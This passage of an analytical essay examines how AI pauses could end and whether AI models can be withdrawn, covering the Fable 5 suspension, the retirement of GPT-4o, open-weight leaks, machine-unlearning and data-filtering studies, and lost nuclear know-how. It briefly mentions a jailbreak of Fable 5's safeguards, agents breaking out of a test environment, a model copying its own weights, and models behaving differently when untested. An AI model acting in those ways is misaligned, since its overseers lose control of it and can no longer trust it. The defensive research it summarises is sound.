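Among these proposals, only Plan A lets a pause end without a further decision. The draft treaties also differ on this point. Finke's would expire after five years unless its members acted, while the one from Scher and colleagues has no end date.

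### When the date comes first

A pause with a fixed end date could end before safety researchers solve the problem that justified it, because nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. If researchers had a 15 percent chance of solving the problem each year, they would have a 56 percent chance of solving it within five years. A five-year pause would therefore have a 44 percent chance of ending before they solved it. A ten-year pause would cut that chance to 20 percent, but it would also mean a longer delay if researchers succeeded early and nobody could end the pause sooner.

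A legislature can extend a pause if the research is late, but past sunset clauses suggest that recent events and the balance of parties would influence the vote at least as much as the research. Companies would also prepare for the end date. By 2040 they could have new data centres ready and training runs planned, so an extension announced in the last months would cost them far more than one announced in 2037.

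An administrative event can also come too early. A department could hire its staff, copy the companies' existing safety policies into its rules and declare itself ready within a year. Using the pause to set up the department might still be worthwhile if the department was good at refusing dangerous models, but new staff under heavy pressure to finish would have written its first rules.

Technical thresholds fail in the same way when they measure the wrong thing. A developer could show in a thousand tests that its model no longer helped with hacking and still not know how the model would behave when it detected that it wasn't being tested.

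### When one side can block the exit

Consensus is the easiest condition to block, because everyone whose agreement it requires has some power to prevent it. Suppose 12 percent of the relevant scientists believe that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, and no experiment would change their minds. If broad consensus means 80 percent agreement, the other scientists could still reach it. If it means 90 percent, the prohibition can never end. The 2025 statement gives no percentage and does not specify whose opinions count. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but would profit from a restart, so whether their opinions count could decide the result.

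The public might oppose lifting a prohibition on superintelligence for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the November 2026 elections, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres, and Landes reports that about 33 restrictive ones passed. (Sanders gave a higher figure in a speech, 46 of 47 communities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.) The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and people with those concerns might also oppose lifting the prohibition.

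Technical findings are harder to block if the parties agree on the tests beforehand. But a developer that had fallen behind could still dispute the results to gain time to catch up with the leader. A shared auditor would reduce this problem if no single developer could dismiss the auditor.

### Is an unmet condition a reason to wait?

Advocates of restraint reply that a pause should last until its safety condition is met, because anyone who restarted earlier would lack the knowledge they had stopped to obtain. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but that he would rather be "safe than sorry".

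The strength of this reply depends on how informative the condition is. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a system is safe. Testers would certify a safe system within ten years with 80 percent probability, and would wrongly certify a dangerous one with 5 percent probability. If ten years pass without a certificate, the chance that the system is safe falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

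The lack of a certificate is then good evidence of danger. But if proof is so difficult that a safe system has only a 10 percent chance of being certified in ten years, the result is about 49 percent, and people have learned almost nothing from a decade of waiting. Barnett's doubts about proving safety suggest the second case. An unstaffed agency provides no evidence about safety, so the advocates' reply does not justify a pause that continues only because the Senate has refused to confirm a secretary.

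Waiting for an uninformative condition can still be justified if the danger is large enough. In the earlier example of an invented technology, developing it after an uninformative pause was worth −1 because only one period of benefits remained. If nine periods had remained, it would have been worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 71. Someone who expects a catastrophe large enough to outweigh all the future benefits therefore has good reason to keep waiting, while someone who supported the pause only to learn more no longer has that reason.

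A proposal could make the end of a pause depend on both a date and a finding by a panel of technical experts, but it would have to specify what happens if the panel cannot agree by that date. One law could end the pause after five years unless the panel found a specified danger. Another could continue the pause unless the panel found that developers had met a specified standard. If the panel could not agree, development would restart under the first law and the pause would continue under the second.

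## Which deployed models can be withdrawn

Developers host many of the most widely used AI systems themselves and can switch them off in an afternoon. For these systems, the asymmetry argument's premise that nobody can take back an AI system once people are using it is false. Besides cutting off access, a full recall requires someone to reach every copy of the weights and deal with any models that other people have made from the original. How much of this is possible depends on who holds the weights.

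| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Leaked or stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | The developer can do it within hours | The developer can close its own download page | The developer never controlled access to these copies |
| Reach every copy | All copies are on computers that the developer or its licensees run | Most holders are unknown, and they have permission to keep the file | Most holders are unknown and have a reason to hide |
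| Deal with derived models | Versions customised on the developer's servers stop too | They keep working | They keep working |

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

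The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, but objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a narrow finding. It said that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

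The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained another classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

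When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier blocked more harmless programming requests and passed them to an older model. For the first week, subscribers could apply only half of their usage allowance to Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in one group's tests, though nobody has verified the figure.

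The order shows how quickly a government can recall a hosted model without a new law or access to the weights. Such a recall can also affect people the order isn't about, as this one did when Americans lost access along with foreign nationals. The order could not recall what Fable 5 had already produced. Customers kept any code it had written for them, and anyone who had saved enough of its answers could have used them to train another model.

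### The long retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had far more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that OpenAI gave no notice period (Willison 2025).

Users immediately protested the removal of GPT-4o, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for some paying subscribers. By 12 August it was a standard option for all paying subscribers. VentureBeat reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

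*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most vocal users objected but not how many others felt the same.

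OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had by then made GPT-4o's successors warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that a petition with more than 20,000 signatures did not change the decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February, although its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

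Software companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general versions there on 14 January 2027, more than 17 months after it first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) will stop working the same day because they also run on OpenAI's servers.

Some users still want GPT-4o back. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive. That would permanently meet the users' demand, but OpenAI could never withdraw the model again, whatever anyone later learned about it.

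### Collingridge's dilemma

OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o as easily in 2026 as on the day it launched, but more people would object and they would have more work to redo. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

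The two withdrawals illustrate opposite sides of Collingridge's dilemma. The government stopped Fable 5 after three days, before many customers could have built anything around it, but it acted on one disputed report. Much of the evidence of harm from GPT-4o came late. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update within days because it had made the model flatter users too much. Later that year several families sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides, but by then some users regarded the model as a friend.

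Still, two cases cannot show how quickly models become harder to withdraw. Anthropic was obeying a legal order, so its users' objections could not have kept Fable 5 running, whereas OpenAI was making a commercial choice and could give way to its users.

Users' attachment to models may also make the problem worse than Collingridge expected. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of Japanese users' reactions, argues that companies may keep old models running despite known safety weaknesses to avoid a backlash. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that users of a model tuned for emotional warmth may come to oppose its retirement. A company that makes its model more lovable therefore makes it harder to withdraw, even if it doesn't intend to.

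Dependence can fall again if users can switch to another model. OpenAI's second attempt at withdrawal succeeded after it had copied some of what people liked into newer models. Businesses can protect themselves by writing software that works with several models. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires most widely available models, but reserves the right to give less for safety reasons. In an emergency, a hospital that relied on a single model could lose it overnight, and a regulator who knew this might hesitate to order the recall.

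A recall works well against harm that builds up over months, such as the harm from bad advice, but may come too late for a cyberattack that takes an hour. If a model copied its own weights to outside computers, as some researchers fear, switching off the developer's servers would not be enough to withdraw it.

In the earlier example of a hypothetical technology, a recall chance above 10 percent made immediate development better than a pause, provided the pause was sure to end on time. A hosted model could plausibly meet that threshold for many kinds of harm, but an open-weight model almost certainly could not. The same calculation can therefore support building a system but not publishing its weights.

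### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could apply to use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or helped people get them, and some pages disappeared. But people were also sharing the files directly between computers, so Meta had no central website to ask to remove them.

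In March, a programmer got LLaMA running on a laptop. That month, researchers at Stanford University, who had obtained the model from Meta, trained its smallest version further for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. About a week later, they took down its public demonstration because of the running costs and the model's false or harmful answers. Their data and instructions stayed online, and others used them to make similar models.

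Meta soon stopped trying to keep such weights private. In July 2023 it published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model belonging to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the person credit the company, but did not demand that they remove the file.

Unlike these public leaks, a secret theft might produce only one stolen copy. That would in principle make a recall easier, but the developer might not know who had the copy or even that it existed. Outside researchers could not download the stolen model to study it, and the thief would have good reason to keep it hidden.

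### Why a new licence does not recall a file

When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, the law usually allows people to keep them. Many developers use standard open licences such as Apache 2.0, which they can't revoke for users who follow the terms. A developer can put a stricter licence on its next model, but people may keep using the old one under the old terms. Meta's Llama licences require users who break the rules to delete their copies, but to enforce this, Meta would have to find each offender and perhaps go to court, possibly in a country that doesn't recognise its claim.

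A takedown notice can only stop new downloads from one website. Asking everyone who already has the file to delete it would probably fail too, because any one surviving copy could be duplicated to replace the others. If 1,000 people hold a model and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked, ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none would survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

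Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. By September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba had counted more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and 170,000 models derived from them. These figures overstate the number of people with copies because some automated systems download the same file every time they start. But even if only one download in a thousand led to a lasting copy, Meta would have to find a million copies to withdraw Llama.

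The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that once developers release a model's weights, the option to withdraw it is "lost permanently", along with the ability to monitor users or improve the safeguards on every copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists benefits that come from developers losing this control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can change that model or retire it the way OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

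### How soon open models catch up

Open-weight models also limit what recalling a hosted model can achieve. If a government permanently withdrew a hosted model because it had a dangerous skill, an open-weight model might have the same skill within months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure combines many tests of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed overall ability and found a longer lag, of eight months, when it tested one leading Chinese model (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

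AISI looked only at cyber skills, and in July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from November 2025.

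It is not clear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025, and in October 2026 Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

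If the lag stayed between four and eight months, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. A permanent recall of Fable 5 would therefore have kept its abilities from the public for less than a year, unless governments had also restricted the publication of weights. That delay is still somewhat useful, since AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

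### How much do unrecallable copies matter?

One reply is that old models soon lose their importance. RedMonk (2026) compares small open models on a test of school mathematics. A Llama model from July 2023 scored 15 percent, and a slightly larger IBM model from May 2026 scored 93 percent. Hardly anyone would now choose the older one. The LLaMA leak alarmed two US senators enough that they wrote to Meta, but it no longer matters much.

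But a model does not become less capable because a better one exists. A model that can help with a crime in 2026 can give the same help in 2036, though whether that help is still useful depends on the target. Companies fix flaws in their software, so an old model's knowledge of those flaws gradually loses value, but people can't update their bodies in the same way to resist a disease. The newer models that make an old one obsolete may also have open weights, in which case the abilities that no one can withdraw keep growing.

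Scarce hardware limits the largest models more effectively. The Chinese company Moonshot has published models with about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, holding such a model in memory would take 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $400,000 in 2025. Most people would have to rent computers, so a government could cut off most casual users by ordering cloud companies to stop running a recalled model. This would not stop people who own enough chips or rent them abroad. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

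Supporters of open weights add that defenders have the models too. Security teams can search their own software for flaws, and independent researchers can study a model more closely than its developer might allow. How far this offsets the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders can act faster. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Defenders using the same model might have found the flaws earlier, but they would still have had to wait for millions of people to install the update.

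Developers can most easily keep their options open before they publish a model's weights. In a staged release, a developer can host the model first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. This keeps quasi-option value because the developer can still decide whether to publish. Some harms won't appear during the hosted stage because they require outsiders to alter the weights. A developer could also try to remove a dangerous ability before publishing.

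Staged release works only while no one else publishes a similar model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to write convincing fake news, and published only the smallest version. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

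## Experiments on removing capabilities from trained models

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a model might try to remove it, a process called machine unlearning. If unlearning worked reliably, mistakes in building AI would be easier to correct, because a developer could fix a hosted model without switching it off, or remove the skill before publishing the model's weights. So far, researchers have had more success keeping knowledge out of a model during training than removing it afterwards.

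### Why nobody can simply delete a skill

In training, a language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts nearly all the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Training on a paper about viruses therefore changes weights that also affect the model's grammar and arithmetic, and later batches change the same weights again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an operator can delete an entry from a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's weights.

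Research on unlearning grew out of privacy law. The European Union gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, and retraining a whole model after every request would be extremely expensive. The original aim, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), was to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. Complete success would mean that the model permanently behaved as if it had never seen the data. Researchers usually can't guarantee this for language models, so they judge their methods by test scores.

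Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from preventing an output. Developers remove information by training a model without it. To prevent an output, they filter the model's answers or train it not to produce that output, which may leave the information in the weights. Removing information doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce it. A model trained without a certain phone number might still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Developers trained the image generator CommonCanvas without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw him because he appeared in licensed personal photographs.

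The same problem arises with hazardous science. A developer can leave one paper on designing viruses out of the training data, but a model may piece together much of the same knowledge from many harmless papers.

Preventing the output may be enough for a hosted model, because users see only the answers and the developer can keep improving the filters. The developer of an open-weight model needs to remove the capability itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

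### Four training methods

Ordinary training reduces a number called the loss. For each token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.7, and 0.1 percent gives 6.9. The main unlearning methods change either this objective or the text it applies to.

The most dependable way to remove a capability is to delete the unwanted documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The training objective stays the same, and the deleted documents cannot have affected the new weights. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it costs about as much as the original training.

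A cheaper method starts from the finished model and penalises it for correct predictions on the unwanted topic. The developer minimises

(loss on ordinary text) − λ × (loss on the unwanted topic),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the second loss up. That loss has no upper limit, so training can continue to push after the model has become useless on the topic, and damage weights that other skills need.

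Another method disrupts the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which each layer of the model converts the text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let *h* be a representation in the model under training, *h*₀ the same representation in the frozen copy, and *u* a chosen direction. Training then minimises

‖*h*(hazardous) − (*h*₀(hazardous) + *cu*)‖² + α‖*h*(ordinary) − *h*₀(ordinary)‖².

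The first term moves the representations of hazardous text away from their original values, by a distance that depends on *c*. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were.

A developer can also filter the data before the first training run. This gives the same result as retraining without the documents, but the developer pays for only one run. The developer must know in advance which topics to leave out.

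### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the representation method and a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The test is a set of multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to write. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the researchers asked about closely related knowledge instead. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a later version with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

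Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from two open-weight models, Zephyr (7 billion weights) and Yi (34 billion). Random guessing would score 25 percent on the first three tests in the table.

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
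| General knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Conversation (rating) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

LLMU, an older method that penalises correct predictions, did much worse on Zephyr. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5 percent, and the conversation rating fell to 1, the lowest possible.

The new method also removed too much. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost a lot of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and system administrators need. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify losing useful knowledge.

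In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on the biology questions. A model that had never been trained on the subject might therefore use such clues to beat the 29 percent that Zephyr scored after unlearning. Zephyr's low score suggests that unlearning disrupted how the model handled the topic rather than restoring the ignorance it would have had without the data.

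Researchers have often found that knowledge suppressed after training remains recoverable.

### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues tested a way to prevent a capability instead of removing it after training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and the others on versions without most of the material on hazardous biology.

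The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms that the researchers had compiled from biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another version, a classifier examined the flagged documents during the final phase of training and readmitted the harmless ones, which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.4 to 5 percent. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as training the model.

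The filtered models scored close to chance when the researchers tested each answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with the best method for suppressing capabilities after training.

The main advantage of filtering was that its effects lasted. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the excluded subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not undo the effect either. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but they caution that discarding so many documents could still have effects that standard tests miss.

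They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good data on the hazardous subject to be a larger obstacle, although they did not test how hard such data would be to obtain.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Any scientific paper that a developer leaves out of the training data is still available to people, and to models that can search for it.

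Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering this information out of the training data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent relative to chance, without loss of useful abilities. The actual score may change little. On a four-choice test, where chance is 25 percent, a model that scored 34 percent before filtering would score 31 percent afterwards.

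Few groups outside the large companies can afford such experiments, and the companies disclose little about their own filtering. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, also left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They published no unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much difference the filtering made.

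### Stronger results in 2026

Discarding a whole document loses its harmless parts, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens and kept the surrounding text. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they removed medical content as a harmless substitute and tried to preserve biology. An article about indoor farming, for example, might contain just one medical remark, that clean growing conditions reduce food poisoning, and the rest could be kept.

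Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights after filtering medical text out of the training data. When they removed individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they discarded whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

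Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, a later version of the representation method from 2024. In the largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU. The gap widened with model size, which suggests that unlearning after training will fall further behind filtering in larger models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with penalties for correct predictions during training. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone did. Penalties that had worked badly on finished models were therefore useful when applied earlier.

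A third approach lets the model learn the hazardous topic, but only in weights that the developer can later remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), hazardous text changes only a reserved set of weights. When the model trains on ordinary text, the software sets those weights to zero so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently, but could keep a complete version for trusted users.

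*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that had already been trained. When the researchers only restricted which weights new hazardous text could change, 68.4 percent of the target knowledge remained in the model's ordinary weights, by the paper's measure. The restriction kept new knowledge out of those weights but did not remove what was already there. Adding two more techniques reduced the remaining share to 64.3 percent.

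### Deciding before anyone knows

Preventing a model from learning a capability works better than removing it later, but developers must choose what to prevent before they have a model to test. If they discover an unexpected skill after training, the reliable remedy is to train the model again. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, that would have used more than a hundred times as much compute as running the classifier before training. If the model's weights were already public, releasing a retrained version would not affect the copies people already had.

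Filtering is also a restraint that the developer can reverse fairly cheaply. Rathi and Radford found that most of its effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the excluded material later without restarting training. They suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They expect adding the material back to be expensive for an attacker, though this would presumably be less of an obstacle for a government with its own experts and data centres.

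### Larger models and broader skills

Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest model of published size in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights, while some open-weight models have about a trillion. Research on unlearning has been slow to move to larger models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses Zephyr, the smaller model from the 2024 experiments, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists applying unlearning to larger models and guaranteeing forgetting as unsolved problems.

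Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed, or from material it found with a search tool.

The experiments also concentrate on factual knowledge in narrow fields. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has worked less well against toxic language and the willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect this is because precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, whereas a general tendency doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. Li and colleagues warn of a different problem with hacking, which is that making a model unlearn cybersecurity could hurt defenders as much as attackers.

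It is hard to say what a developer would delete to remove a skill such as planning. Recipes, project reports, detective novels and computer programs all show people working towards a goal in steps, and a model trained without any of them would be of little use. None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to plan, which OpenAI's agents needed to break out of their test environment in July 2026.

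## Whether technical knowledge can be lost

An industry can lose skills as people retire and die, though a trained model keeps its skills for as long as someone keeps the file. The asymmetry argument relies partly on the common belief that nobody can uninvent a technology. If some of the knowledge behind AI would fade during a long pause, development is easier to undo than that belief suggests, but the pause is also harder to undo.

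### What bomb designers could not write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the ability to build nuclear weapons, the usual example of an invention that is here to stay, could be lost. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and have not written down, perhaps because they can't, just as most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. This knowledge disappears if the people who have it never pass it on. If all weapons work stopped for about two generations, engineers with full blueprints might still have to reinvent part of the bomb, and relearning the lost skills could be as hard as learning them the first time.

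*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints their evidence, which includes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that even the best programs left out important physics. They were fairly satisfied if a test explosion came within 25 percent of the predicted size. For the rest they relied on judgment, which newcomers learned by working beside experienced designers. A trained physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. The country had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't.

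Factory workers had skills of this kind too. Before bonding two metals in one cruise-missile warhead, they had to remove all the oxide from a surface, and they could judge when it was clean better by eye than with any instrument.

The physicists who started the American bomb project underestimated the practical work it would take. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical part. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as learning to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

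### Why copying took longer than inventing

Every later nuclear weapons programme whose dates are known took longer than the United States' project. The American government published a history of that project in 1945, and by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book contained even the design of the hydrogen bomb. If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, the later programmes should have been much faster than the American one.

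| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known bomb design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment; scraps of design data |
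| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear |

The Soviet Union had a description of the American atomic bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

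Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory. But they did not know how to make a container that would not react with molten plutonium. The explosive parts shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme collected published research, computer programs and specialised machines from Western companies, but it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. However, Israel had also bombed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq's plutonium.

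### Objections from the same history

The dates in the table depended on more than design skill. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually a much larger job than designing the bomb. The countries also differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also concede that their interviewees had a reason to stress experience, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although the few who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered.

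Some of the historical record fits poorly with the argument that technical knowledge can be lost. Other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have worked, which is surprising if outsiders can't learn the essential skills without help. The United States took seven years to go from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of the four countries that later did the same took less time.

An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that newcomers can learn a great deal from published sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them access only to unclassified material. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble building theirs.

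Equipment can also replace skills that people once needed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, a laboratory often depended on one technician who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Bomb builders who came later could likewise buy fast computers and precise machine tools that the first designers did not have, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

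Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", which the original article made only in a qualified sense.

### Fogbank

The United States lost and relearned part of its bomb-making knowledge within about twenty years. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Production ended in the 1990s. By 2000, when the government began preparing to refurbish the warheads, almost everyone who knew how to make the material had left, and workers had dismantled all of the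 production facilities except a small pilot plant.

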